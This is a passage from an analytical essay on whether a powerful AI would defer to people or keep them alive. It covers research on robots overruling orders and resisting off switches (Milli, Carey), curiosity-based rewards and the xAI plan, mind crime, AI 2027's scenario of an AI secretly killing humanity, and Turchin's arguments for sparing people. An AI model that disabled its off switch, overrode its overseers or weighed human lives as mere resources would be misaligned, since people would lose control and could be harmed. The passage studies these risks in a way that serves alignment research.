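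Other simulations in the same study show how much this depends on knowing the kind of error. An observer that mistook systematic errors for random noise could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its original guess. An observer that assumed the right type of error often did better, even if it was wrong about the degree. But all the people in these tests were simulated, and real people mix many kinds of error.

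*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies many rounds in which a person gives a robot an order and the robot either obeys or does something else. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses all the orders so far to infer what the person wants, and then does whatever seems best for her.

If the second robot has a correct model of her and makes the best use of her orders, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, because it disobeys only when it expects to do better. The two behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. In the simulations, the second robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The worse her judgement was, the more she eventually gained from its independence, but the robot also learned more slowly because her orders were noisier.

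### When the agent is the one making the mistake

The robot's advantage depends on a good model of the person. Suppose it chooses routes, and its model of her preferences includes speed and price but not scenery. If she orders a slow, expensive route along the coast, no preference the robot can represent would make this the best choice, so it concludes that she has made a mistake.

Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked features like this disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models contained extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the always-obedient ones. The researchers therefore recommend giving robots models that are too rich rather than too simple.

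Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model of what a person wants is missing something. The robot obeys the person's first ten orders, whatever they are. It then checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been its only evidence of what the person wanted. A robot with a complete model would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot often would not have, this suggests its model is incomplete, and it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

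*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an agent with a more serious fault. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that causes the agent to count the −50 as +54. A faulty agent therefore rates the risky plan above the safe one in both cases, and nothing the person says about her preferences will change that.

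The fault and the harmful case coincide 5% of the time, which reduces her expected result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so her expected result is negative whatever orders she gives. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent is still unsure what she wants, but stopping isn't the best choice under any of the possibilities it considers. When she correctly tells it to stop, it has to treat her order as a mistake, even though it assumes she makes mistakes less than 1% of the time.

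If the programmers force the agent to obey the switch, her expected result rises to 0.9. She orders the safe plan, which gives her 1 if the agent works properly, and switches the agent off if it disobeys. But a faulty agent that knows about the switch may find a way to pursue the risky plan without giving her a chance to use it.

Carey also considers rewarding the agent for shutting down. If the reward is too large, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the agent would expect from continuing, tiny incentives decide what it does. For example, it will avoid the switch if it can gain even slightly by reusing the switch's parts.

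The check proposed by Milli and colleagues could miss some faults too. An agent that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one might predict every order correctly and then always perform the bad action. People need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, so Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module, which Carey thinks is feasible but doesn't show how to achieve.

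### Doubting its own model of the person

One reply to the case for overruling people is that a sensible agent would know its own model might be wrong. Suppose it estimates p at 0.95, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its reasoning is worthless, in which case the plan has a 50% chance of being good. Its probability that the plan is good should then be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. Acting is worth 7.2 and deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.6, so the agent should now defer.

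The agent is more willing to defer when it doubts that the plan is good for her, including when it doubts that it has understood what she wants. Doubt about how often she errs doesn't have this effect. If the agent thinks her error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, deferring is worth the same as if it were certain the rate was 10%.

Some agents lack this doubt because of how they estimate a person's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned someone's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons, using four different estimation methods. The agent never deferred when it kept only its single best guess, but it deferred in some cases under each of the three methods that tracked uncertainty. The evidence was equally weak for all four methods, so the agent's confidence in its single best guess came entirely from the method.

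An agent can also have reason to remain unsure what a person wants, even if that person hardly ever errs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that an order may suit more than one goal. Suppose a man tells his driver to turn left, which is the only good route to the baker's but one of two equally good routes to the chemist's. If the driver initially thought the two destinations equally likely, he should now think there is a two-thirds chance that the man wants the baker's, however rational the man is.

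People need to doubt the agent's judgement too. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines that can refuse orders will sometimes be wrong, so people shouldn't accept every refusal. But the people deciding which refusals to accept also make mistakes, and they may know less than the machine.

Self-doubt gives an agent a reason to defer only while deferring is the best way to resolve the doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If the agent had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence that had studied people closely would have many other sources.

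The optimiser might still be unsure which human choices were mistakes, since behaviour alone doesn't reveal that. But this uncertainty would lead it to defer only if it recognised that its assumptions about human error might be wrong. If it took those assumptions for granted, it could dismiss a justified objection as another mistake.

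## Would an agent that valued knowledge for its own sake keep people?

An agent might leave people alive because it found them interesting, even if it didn't respect their judgement or care about them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the entrepreneur Elon Musk both expect curious machines to take an interest in people. Schmidhuber thinks the interest would fade, while Musk thinks it would give an AI a lasting reason to want humanity to flourish.

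### Schmidhuber's and Musk's predictions

In an interview with The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber predicted that AI systems will be extremely interested in people until the systems understand life and civilisation. After that, he expects them to be much more interested in one another. He thinks they will move into space, where there is far more sunlight than on Earth, and have very little to do with people.

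Curiosity therefore protects people only at the start of Schmidhuber's story. After that he relies on a comparison with frogs, which are still plentiful even though people are much cleverer and have no wish to exterminate them. He thinks the worst conflicts arise between beings that share goals, which is why man's worst enemy is another man. But he admits that people have wiped out many species by accident. Frogs are not a reassuring example, since about two in five amphibian species are now at risk of extinction, often because people have cleared their habitats. The sunlight in space does not guarantee people's safety either, because an agent with vast resources elsewhere could still gain by adding Earth's, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued against Tipler.

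Schmidhuber doesn't claim that every AI system will be curious. In an earlier email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he expected users to give self-improving AIs many different goals, some in conflict with people's. He thought physical laws and available resources would determine which goals spread. A curious system that used its resources to study people might then lose out to one that used them to multiply.

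Musk has made curiosity the basis of a plan for AI safety. When he launched his AI company xAI, he said its purpose was to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He argued that an AI with this goal would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because then someone would have to decide whose morality to use. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), one of the main criticisms of the plan.

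Musk still held this view in 2026. In a video that circulated early that year, he called a maximally curious AI "the safest AI", according to The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*. His rocket company SpaceX said in a stock market filing that it would absorb xAI and that AI would help it "to understand the true nature of the universe", as TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions* reported.

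Musk made this case at greater length in February 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Elon Musk*. He argued that only a mind that exists and is curious can understand the universe, so an AI that aimed to understand it would want intelligence to last and spread. It would also want humanity to continue, because it would want to understand where humanity will go. Musk said he loves Mars but finds it "kind of boring" compared with Earth, because it is a bunch of rocks.

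Patel objected that people are trying to understand the universe too, but they aren't helping chimpanzees spread. Musk pointed to the protected areas that people have created for chimpanzees. Patel asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would allow only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all identical, and would destroy the information associated with humanity and any chance to see how humanity might develop.

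This answer is better than the comparison with rocks, because it weighs what the agent would gain by removing people against what it would lose. A paperclip maximiser values each extra paperclip as much as the last, but a curious agent may learn nothing from another copy of the same robot. But Patel suggested that the agent could make a million different kinds of robot. People would be competing with the most informative thing the agent could do with their land and energy, and nobody knows what that would be.

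Musk presented all of this as probable rather than certain, and he didn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's model, to remember to expand human consciousness. If Grok adopted that goal, it would have a reason other than curiosity to keep people.

Some of Musk's later remarks fit his argument less well. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious system would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen, and would probably treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, marking out the boundary and leaving them alone. 虎嗅网's October *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese version of the interview, includes both remarks. 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) reports his guess in December that aliens had never made contact because they might find human civilisation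 too primitive, like travellers who sail past an island of chimpanzees after one look. A superintelligence could react in the same way.

Musk also told Isaacson that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it will cut boring simulations short, so the most important thing is "just don't be boring" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*). A curious superintelligence that followed the same rule would keep people only while they held its attention, so their survival would depend heavily on how it measured interest.

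### Three ways to reward curiosity

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines curiosity in terms of data compression. His agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to record it. Whenever it finds one, it gets a reward in proportion to the number of bits it has saved:

reward = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, L_old(h) is the number of bits it needed to record h before the improvement, and L_new(h) is the number it needs afterwards. Discovering Newton's law of gravity earned a large reward in this sense, because one short formula replaced long records of how apples and other objects fall.

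A plain record of 1,000 coin flips takes 1,000 bits. If the agent discovers that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, it can use shorter codes for the common sequences and cut the record by about 531 bits, to 469. If the coin is fair, no code will shorten the record on average. If the coin always lands heads, the agent makes one big saving and then has nothing left to find. Schmidhuber's agent is therefore interested in patterns that it can find but hasn't found yet. It would get bored in front of a screen of static, which it can never compress, and in permanent darkness, which it has already compressed.

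Laurent Orseau proposed a different kind of agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). One version chooses the action whose result it is least able to predict. It measures this by entropy:

H = −Σ P(o) × log₂ P(o)

P(o) is the probability the agent gives to each possible observation o. In a world without chance, seeking observations with low P(o) is a sensible way to pursue knowledge, because every observation the agent couldn't predict rules out some theory about the world. But where there is real chance, the agent will watch static forever, because static stays unpredictable.

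Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter dealt with this problem in 2013 by designing an agent that seeks information gain, meaning the amount it expects to learn about which theory is true:

G = H − Σ P(t) × H(t)

P(t) is the probability of theory t, and H(t) is the entropy that the observation would still have if the agent knew t was true. The subtraction takes out the part of the surprise that is pure chance. The following table shows both measures, in bits, for an agent about to flip a coin:

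| What the agent knows about the coin | Entropy of the next flip | Information gain from the next flip |
|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1 | 0 |
| It always lands on the same side, but the agent doesn't know which | 1 | 1 |
| It lands on one side 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which | 1 | 0.53 |

An agent that seeks entropy has no preference among these coins at first. Once it has flipped them all many times, only the fair coin still gives it a full bit of surprise, so it flips that one from then on. An agent that seeks information gain never has a reason to flip the fair coin, and it soon stops flipping the others.

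Compression progress and information gain are both zero for noise, but they can differ greatly on other data. An agent that learns which way the 90% coin leans gains at most 1 bit of information, but it can then save 531 bits when compressing a record of 1,000 flips.

### How long people would stay interesting

Suppose that studying people saves an agent 400 bits in the first period, 200 in the second and 100 in the third, halving each time, while another subject saves 150 bits in every period. The agent will study people for two periods and then switch to the other subject, because 100 is less than 150. Over six periods it saves 600 + 600 = 1,200 bits. It would have saved 787.5 bits by studying people throughout, and 900 by ignoring them.

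This matches Schmidhuber's prediction that AIs will lose interest once they understand civilisation. His agent could leave before it understands people completely, because, he says, it will also get bored with things that would take more effort to compress than something else would.

The agent in the example might come back. If the other subject's yield dropped below 100 bits, people would be the better subject again, which gives the agent some reason to keep them in the meantime. But if the halving continues, people have only 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 bits left to offer. If the agent could use their land for research that saved just 1 bit per period, it would gain more by taking the land, provided it was willing to wait a little over 200 periods. It could also go on looking for patterns in its stored records of people after they were dead. (Whether scans or simulated people could replace the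 living ones is a further question.)

The best reply is that people keep inventing languages, religions, jokes and games, which contain patterns that weren't there before. In the example, suppose that human life starts with 800 bits' worth of undiscovered patterns and the agent finds half of what remains in each period it spends on people. Without new patterns, it finds the original 400, 200 and 100 bits. Now suppose that people add 100 bits' worth of new patterns after every period.

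The agent saves 400 bits by studying people in the first period, 250 in the second and 175 in the third. In the fourth, people would yield only 137.5 bits, so it studies the other subject instead. New patterns build up in the meantime, and it returns in the fifth period, when people would yield 187.5 bits. After that it studies people every other period, as long as they keep inventing things at the same rate. If they added more than 150 bits per period, it would never leave. If they added 10, it would return about once every 15 periods.

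So in this model, a living culture could hold a curious agent's interest indefinitely, but only if it kept producing patterns that were new to the agent. These may be much rarer than patterns that are new to people. Once the agent has a good theory of how songwriters work, that theory may already cover next year's hits. Details that no theory could predict are noise to the agent and save it no bits. Human inventions would have to contain regularities it hasn't yet understood, and a superintelligence would presumably understand most kinds of human regularity before long.

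Whatever the agent studies instead of people might also become more interesting. Schmidhuber expects AIs to become more interested in one another, and a society of AIs could produce new patterns much faster than a human one. People would then have to accumulate many more new patterns before the agent returned to studying them.

If the agent measures knowledge by information gain, there is a limit to what it can learn from people. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely theories of human behaviour, one of which is true, it can gain at most 10 bits by finding out which. Starting with a million theories would raise the limit only to about 20 bits. People would remain interesting only if the agent needed a very long time to tell the true theory apart from every alternative it could think of.

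### What might satisfy curiosity better than people

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent like Schmidhuber's could do far better than study people. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests it could build devices that turn a simple seed into complicated output and then reveal the seed. Yudkowsky first put this objection to Schmidhuber in 2009, after Schmidhuber's talk at a conference.

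Suppose that each device takes a random 128-bit number as its seed and turns it into a million bits that look like static. The agent records the bits and can't find any pattern in them. When the device reveals the seed, the agent can replace the whole record with the seed and a short program that regenerates the output. This saves more than 999,000 bits, compared with the 400 it saved in its first period of studying people. The agent can then build another device, or a billion more, and save as much with each.

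Nothing in the reward formula penalises this, though people find it hollow. Schmidhuber can't object that the agent planted the patterns itself, because he explicitly rewards creating regularities as well as discovering them. He could exclude planted patterns from the definition, but then he would have to distinguish them from the patterns scientists create when they breed a new plant or set up an experiment.

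The trick works because the agent has limited computing power. A compressor with unlimited computing power would find the seed by trying every possibility, so it would never record the output at full length and would gain no further compression when the device revealed the seed. But Schmidhuber's theory is about limited observers, and even a superintelligence might be unable to try 2¹²⁸ seeds.

The devices are much less effective against an agent that seeks information gain. Such an agent learns at most 128 bits from each device, however long the output is. If its theories are only about general laws, it learns nothing, because it already knows how the devices work and a random seed carries no information about those laws. But if its theories also cover particular facts, each seed is a new fact, and the agent could keep collecting them forever.

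The same distinction applies to people. There may be only a modest number of general laws about human behaviour, in which case the agent would eventually know them. It would never run out of particular facts about people, such as what each of them ate for breakfast, but it could also collect particular facts endlessly from grains of sand, which are much easier to keep than people.

Alexander raises problems for some other definitions. If an AI measures interest by complexity, it may rank people above moon rocks but random noise above people, and end up replacing people with noise. An AI that wants to be sure of the position of every atom in the solar system could achieve that by destroying the solar system, because there would then be nothing left to be unsure about. These objections defeat some definitions and leave others standing:

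| What the agent seeks | What would serve it better than people |
|---|---|
| Observations with high entropy | Pure noise |
| Certainty about the present state of the world | An empty solar system |
| Bits saved by compression | Devices that reveal their seeds |
| Information gain about general laws | Any subject it understands less well than it understands people |

Information gain comes out best, so someone who wanted a curious AI to keep people might try to build one that values information gain. Alexander doubts that developers could choose an AI's goal so precisely. They would reward an AI for actions that looked curious, and many definitions of curiosity fit the same actions. An AI that explored lost Mayan cities and sent probes to Neptune's moons might have any of the goals in the table. It might also be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children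 because children would make the world more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann have a similar result about people, whose behaviour also fits many different goals.

Alexander thinks this problem is no worse for xAI than for other companies, but he sees some extra risks in its plan to build a maximally curious AI. Developers get practice with AI systems that follow orders because those systems are useful in offices now, but it isn't clear what office work a maximally curious one would do. People could also tell an obedient AI to stop if it began dissecting humans.

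Yudkowsky and Soares make a more general argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, which names xAI's plan. They use the example of an AI that loves symmetry, because "symmetry" sounds less appealing than "truth" or "beauty" and so makes wishful thinking easier to spot. People are roughly symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, but an AI could rearrange the atoms in people and their factories into much more symmetrical things. Even if its odd idea of symmetry ranked people very highly, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive instead of keeping everyone else, and house the clones in something like a farm to fit in more of them.

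They say the same reasoning applies to an AI that values truth. Such an AI could produce endless true statements by doing random arithmetic. Even if it wanted the kinds of truths people tend to express, there would be better ways to get them than keeping people around to talk.

The argument is convincing when people are only a means to something the agent could produce in another way, but less so when the agent wants to know about people themselves. An agent that wanted to see what this particular civilisation would do next, left to itself, couldn't find out by designing a different one. Musk seems to have something like this in mind when he says that an AI would want to see where humanity goes. But the agent's goal would have to be about humanity in particular, and humanity has no special place in the goal "understand the universe".

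### How an interested agent would treat people

Even an agent that never lost interest in people might treat them badly. Alexander points out that many scientists find fruit flies fascinating, but the flies seldom benefit. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Scientists have sometimes kept colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown.

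This objection applies to every definition in the table, since none of them includes anyone's welfare. The treatment of farm animals suggests that being irreplaceable wouldn't help people much. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that hens are the most efficient way people have to produce eggs. Farmers who wanted cheap eggs kept hens, but in terrible conditions, and bred them to lay faster. The pressure to treat hens better came from people who cared about hens as well as eggs.

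A defender of curiosity could reply that some kinds of research require free subjects. Zoologists can't learn how wild chimpanzees live by caging them, and they try not to disturb the animals they observe. If an agent wanted to know how a free civilisation develops, experimenting on its people would ruin the data. This is a good reply to the fear that such an agent would vivisect everyone. It would explain why an agent might set up something like Musk's nature reserve for at least some people, although it could still experiment on others.

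Such a reserve would protect people only from the agent. In 虎嗅网's December *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said a superintelligence would see wars and alliances between countries as people see fights between groups of chimpanzees, which they watch and make notes on. An observer who only makes notes doesn't stop the fighting. He also spoke well of an old proposal to make an AI maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. An AI with that goal would have a reason to stop a war, but it would be a caring agent, because it would be pursuing something good for people, even if it was also curious.

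A purely curious agent's attitude to human irrationality would depend on the kind of error. A perfectly rational person with known aims would soon become predictable, and random mistakes would contain no pattern to discover. Regular errors, such as the framing effect, contain a pattern that takes some work to find. An agent that hadn't finished studying these errors would have a reason to leave them alone, since people who no longer made them would stop supplying the data, but it might instead correct the errors in half the population and compare the two groups.

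The agent would treat human fragility similarly. An agent studying the causes of ageing would need people to grow old, and one studying how civilisations develop over thousands of years would want enough people to survive. If an epidemic broke out, the agent would compare what it could learn from the disease with what it could learn from the people the disease would kill. If it expected to learn 60 bits from the epidemic and 40 from the victims, it would let them die, even if it already had a cure.

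## Could an optimiser study people without keeping them alive?

An agent loses less when people die if it has already recorded what it wants to know about them. Collecting the record can even kill them. In June 1844, men gathering specimens for a dealer killed the last known breeding pair of great auks on an island off Iceland. A museum in Copenhagen still has the birds' organs, and biologists have read DNA from them. But nobody recorded a great auk's call, and biologists can't recover it from the organs.

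An optimiser could both study people and remove them. Whether it kept anyone alive for study would depend on how much more it could learn from living people than from substitutes, and on the resources those people used.

### Substitutes for living people

The easiest substitute for living people is the enormous record they have already left, which includes thousands of experiments on errors of judgement. An optimiser could look up the framing effect, for example. But most people who ever lived wrote nothing down, and the optimiser couldn't use the record to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time.

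Brain scans might preserve some of what people never wrote down. The Cryonics Society, which promotes preserving people after death, cites surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40% that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain. Doctors put the chance of eventual revival at 25%. A superintelligence might preserve brains far better than people can, but it would still have to make sense of them. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but researchers still can't use it to predict everything the worm will do.

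An optimiser could answer many new questions by keeping a small sample of people alive. A random sample of 10,000 people gives almost any percentage to within about one point, and it hardly matters whether the sample comes from a million people or eight billion. An optimiser interested in how individuals choose, fall ill or grow old could learn most of this from a colony of that size. It couldn't use the colony to study things that require a much larger population, such as world wars or the survival of 7,000 languages.

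The agent could also build simulated people from its records and scans. It could put the same simulated person through a decision a thousand times, varying one detail each time, which no experimenter can do with a living subject. But a simulation repeats the mistakes of the model behind it. If the agent wrongly assumed that fear of losing money didn't change with age, its simulated people would behave that way, and it might need real people to discover the error.

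Human fragility makes records and simulations more attractive, because a living person needs air, food and warmth for decades and a file doesn't.

### Simulated people who might suffer

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of computations that matter morally. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for an online reading group on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that simulates people in its own mind to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. The AI might also simulate people to blackmail someone who cares about them, or to make people outside the simulation unsure whether they are simulated too.

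An indifferent agent could harm simulated people without wanting to hurt anyone. Suppose it wants to know which of 1,000 messages would best persuade each of eight billion people. If it tests each message on a separate model of each person, it runs eight trillion models. If the models were detailed enough to be conscious, and some of the messages were frightening, the study could cause far more suffering than the messages could cause in the real population.

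A model could be conscious without being a faithful copy of anyone. Arbital points out that even mundane tasks can involve modelling minds, such as working out what the person who wrote a toaster's instructions meant. It also describes an agent that models whole civilisations to learn how intelligent life might arise elsewhere. Arbital asks the reader to imagine being part of such a model and learning that the superintelligence running it was about to shut it down because it wasn't producing useful information.

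Nobody knows whether a computation can be conscious. A superintelligence might also avoid the problem by accident, since an efficient forecast needn't simulate particular people one at a time. Weather forecasters can estimate a month's average rainfall without simulating each drop. But a commenter on *Superintelligence 12* gave a reason not to dismiss the question. If there were 63 billion simulated people and 7 billion others, and nobody could tell which kind they were, anyone who said that simulated suffering didn't matter would probably be talking about their own suffering, since each person should think it 90% likely that they were simulated.

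A caring agent would need a way to tell which models were safe to run. Yudkowsky has proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". A test that always returned "don't know" would never clear a person by mistake, but it would also rule out every useful model. It is hard to find a test that clears models good enough to predict people but never clears a person. Asking a powerful AI to design the test might not help, because the AI might simulate people to work out the answer.

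The online reference entry *Malignant AI failure mode* lists mind crime among Bostrom's three types of failure that end in existential catastrophe. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* objected that it doesn't belong there, because simulated suffering doesn't stop actual people from carrying on with their lives, and it could easily happen twice. The commenter is right about the classification. This also means that an agent could commit mind crime while leaving everyone alive, and that killing everyone needn't end human suffering if the agent went on studying them in simulation.

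### Two accounts of removal with records

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, combines study with removal. In its "race" ending, the American and Chinese AIs replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which people believe will look after everyone. By 2030 its robot economy has run out of room. Consensus-1 builds factories and solar panels around people for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle.

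Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". Years later, a memory bank holds genomes and scans of humans, other animals and plants.

The AI also engineers human-like creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in office-like rooms, read about the AI's progress and excitedly approve of everything. Part of the AI wants approval, and these creatures provide it better than people do. The scenario doesn't say what the AI expects to learn from the scans, so it illustrates an AI making them but doesn't argue that one would. It is roughly right about the economics, since the living people, unlike the scans, are in the way of the factories.

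Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligence just to kill people, but in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they allow that it might preserve brains "in amber" or record how people's atoms were arranged. In the most plausible way they know for humanity to keep living after such an AI, its probes spread out to harvest the stars and eventually meet distant aliens with their own superintelligence. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and, for their own purposes, run digital humans, who can then debate whether everyone technically died.

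Even an unlikely sale could justify keeping the record. A one-in-a-million chance of a sale worth a million units would make the record worth 1 unit on average, and storing it might use much less. But the same calculation gives the agent no reason to keep the people, because it could sell as many copies of the record as it liked, while a living population would be hard to ship and might die on the way.

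### The value of not deciding yet

The best instrumental reason to spare people is that an agent can kill them later but may be unable to bring them back. Alexey Turchin makes this argument in *Message to any future AI* (2017), which he wrote in the hope that a future AI would read it early in its development. He advises the AI to postpone irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe, because it may discover a use for people that it can't yet foresee.

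By waiting, the agent would gain what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry the same year in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Arrow and Fisher considered someone deciding whether to build on a wilderness. Once he builds, the wilderness is gone, but if he waits and learns that it is worth little, he can still build. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn. The decision-maker needn't dislike risk, so the idea applies to an optimiser that cares only about its expected score.

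Suppose an agent would gain 15 units by killing people now, or 13 by killing them later, since it would have had to do without their resources in the meantime. There is a 10% chance that living people will turn out to be worth 100 units to it, and otherwise they will be worth nothing. If the agent could never find out which, keeping them would be worth 10, so it would kill them now and take the 15. If it expected to find out, waiting would be worth more:

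0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 13 = 21.7

Waiting without learning anything would be worth 13 at best, so the quasi-option value is 21.7 − 13 = 8.7. The overall value of the information is only 21.7 − 15 = 6.7, because an agent that couldn't learn would have taken the 15 immediately. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that the two quantities are distinct but one bounds the other.

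This gives the agent in the example a reason only to delay the decision. In nine cases out of ten, it finds out that people are useless to it and kills them. People might also switch it off while it waits. If that risk lowered the expected value of waiting by 7 units, to 14.7, the agent would kill them now. Turchin replies that the agent could make the risk arbitrarily small. It might do so by disarming people, without yet deciding whether to kill them.

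Records further weaken the case for waiting, because they preserve some of what killing people would otherwise destroy. Suppose that if people turned out to be useful, the agent could get 80 of the 100 units from scans. Killing them now would then be worth 15 + 0.1 × 80 = 23, which is more than the 21.7 it expects from waiting. In this example, the agent waits only if records would preserve less than 67 of the 100 units.

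Turchin supplies this objection himself. If an AI has to kill humanity, he asks it to do so reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them, so that it can reconstruct people when it finds a use for them. This advice makes sense for the victims, but the more reversible killing becomes, the less reason the AI has to keep people alive.

The agent might not face an all-or-nothing choice either. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need modifying when there are many levels of development between none and full. An agent that killed most people but kept a colony of 10,000 might preserve most of the value of being able to study people later, while using very few resources.

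### What living people would add

Suppose everything an agent could learn about people is worth 1,000 units to it, and records and simulations would preserve 990 of them. Living people then add 10 units, and the agent keeps them for study only if the resources this takes are worth less than 10 units to it. The total hardly affects the decision, which would be the same if the knowledge were worth a million units and records and simulations preserved all but 10.

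Keeping a colony would further reduce what the agent gains by keeping the rest of humanity alive. If 10,000 people could supply 9 of the remaining 10 units, everyone else together would add 1. Anyone arguing for keeping humanity therefore has to show that the agent could learn something valuable from billions of living people that it couldn't learn from files or a few villages.

Some writers think a superintelligence would have a lasting reason to study people, because they are the only known species that evolved and then built advanced technology. A superintelligence spreading through space might meet others with similar origins, and a hostile one could take half its galaxy. Turchin expects it to run simulations of the human past for this reason. The simulations would help it estimate how often civilisations produce AIs and explain why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations (the Fermi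 paradox). Humans could remain an important clue for perhaps billions of years.

Even if people were an inexhaustible subject, studying them would have to be worth more to the agent than studying something else. It could learn about evolved minds by breeding its own and running experiments on them, and about alien AIs by studying artificial minds. If it wanted to know how a species comes to build its successor, the most relevant part of human history would be the years before it took control. Those years would already be over, so it would need good records of them. People who live under a superintelligence are no longer an independent civilisation, so watching them for another thousand years would reveal less about how independent ones behave.

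A more general argument is that human civilisation is a store of complexity. Any agent predicts better if it finds more patterns in the world, and most of the known universe is empty space, rock and gas, which have fewer patterns than civilisation. A simulation only works out the consequences of what the agent put into it, whereas real people do things the agent didn't include. On this view, a paperclip maximiser that expected to meet a screwdriver maximiser would want every pattern it could find, so it would leave people alone and watch them.

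Simulation is more useful than the argument implies. In 2017 the chess program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. An agent with limited computing power can learn a lot by working out the consequences of what it already knows.

Free and happy people are also unlikely to be the best possible source of surprise. An agent might get more from a population forced to invent things, from engineered organisms that gave it less trouble, or from a chaotic machine. Defenders can reply, as with a curious agent, that interference spoils the data. But a paperclip maximiser preparing for war needs only the patterns that could help it win, and much of what makes human life complicated has no obvious bearing on fighting a screwdriver maximiser. It would also lose interest as it came to understand people better.

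Turchin's message collects about 40 arguments, many of them long shots that he hopes will be persuasive together. Some of the uses he lists need living people, or at least living brains. People repair and reproduce themselves, and their brains run on little energy, so an AI might have them sort rubbish or work as computers. He admits that nanotechnology could probably sort rubbish more efficiently. Other uses need only information. An AI could trade knowledge about people with aliens, use digital copies of people as parts of its own mind, or store what is unique to each person in case it later proves useful.

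The most unusual argument does require the agent to spare people now. Turchin suggests that the AI can't be sure it isn't in a simulation whose owners are testing how it treats humans. Even a small chance of failing such a test could outweigh the value of using people's atoms. But an unknown tester might want the opposite, such as an AI that ruthlessly pursues its goal. Turchin answers that the cases aren't symmetrical, because an AI that spares people can change its mind later. This answer relies again on irreversibility, and it doesn't explain why testers who cared about kindness would be much more likely than testers who cared about something else. Turchin estimates that his message, or a better one like it, has only about a 1% chance of making an unsafe AI safer.

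### How much it would take to spare people

If living people add only a little, the agent might still keep them if they used even less. Turchin estimates how much matter different degrees of preservation would take:

| What the agent keeps | Matter it has to set aside |
|---|---|
| Information about people | A few milligrams |
| A small group in a space base | Several thousand tonnes or less |
| Everyone, in space stations | About 100 billion tonnes |
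| Everyone, on Earth | 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, the mass of the planet |

Turchin's estimate of milligrams for storing the information is too low if it has to include everyone's brain, because it allows for only exabytes in total. Neuroscientists who imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and at that rate one whole brain would fill more than 1,000 exabytes. At a milligram per exabyte, storage for raw scans of eight billion brains would weigh roughly 10,000 tonnes, which is still about a ten-millionth of the weight of the space stations.

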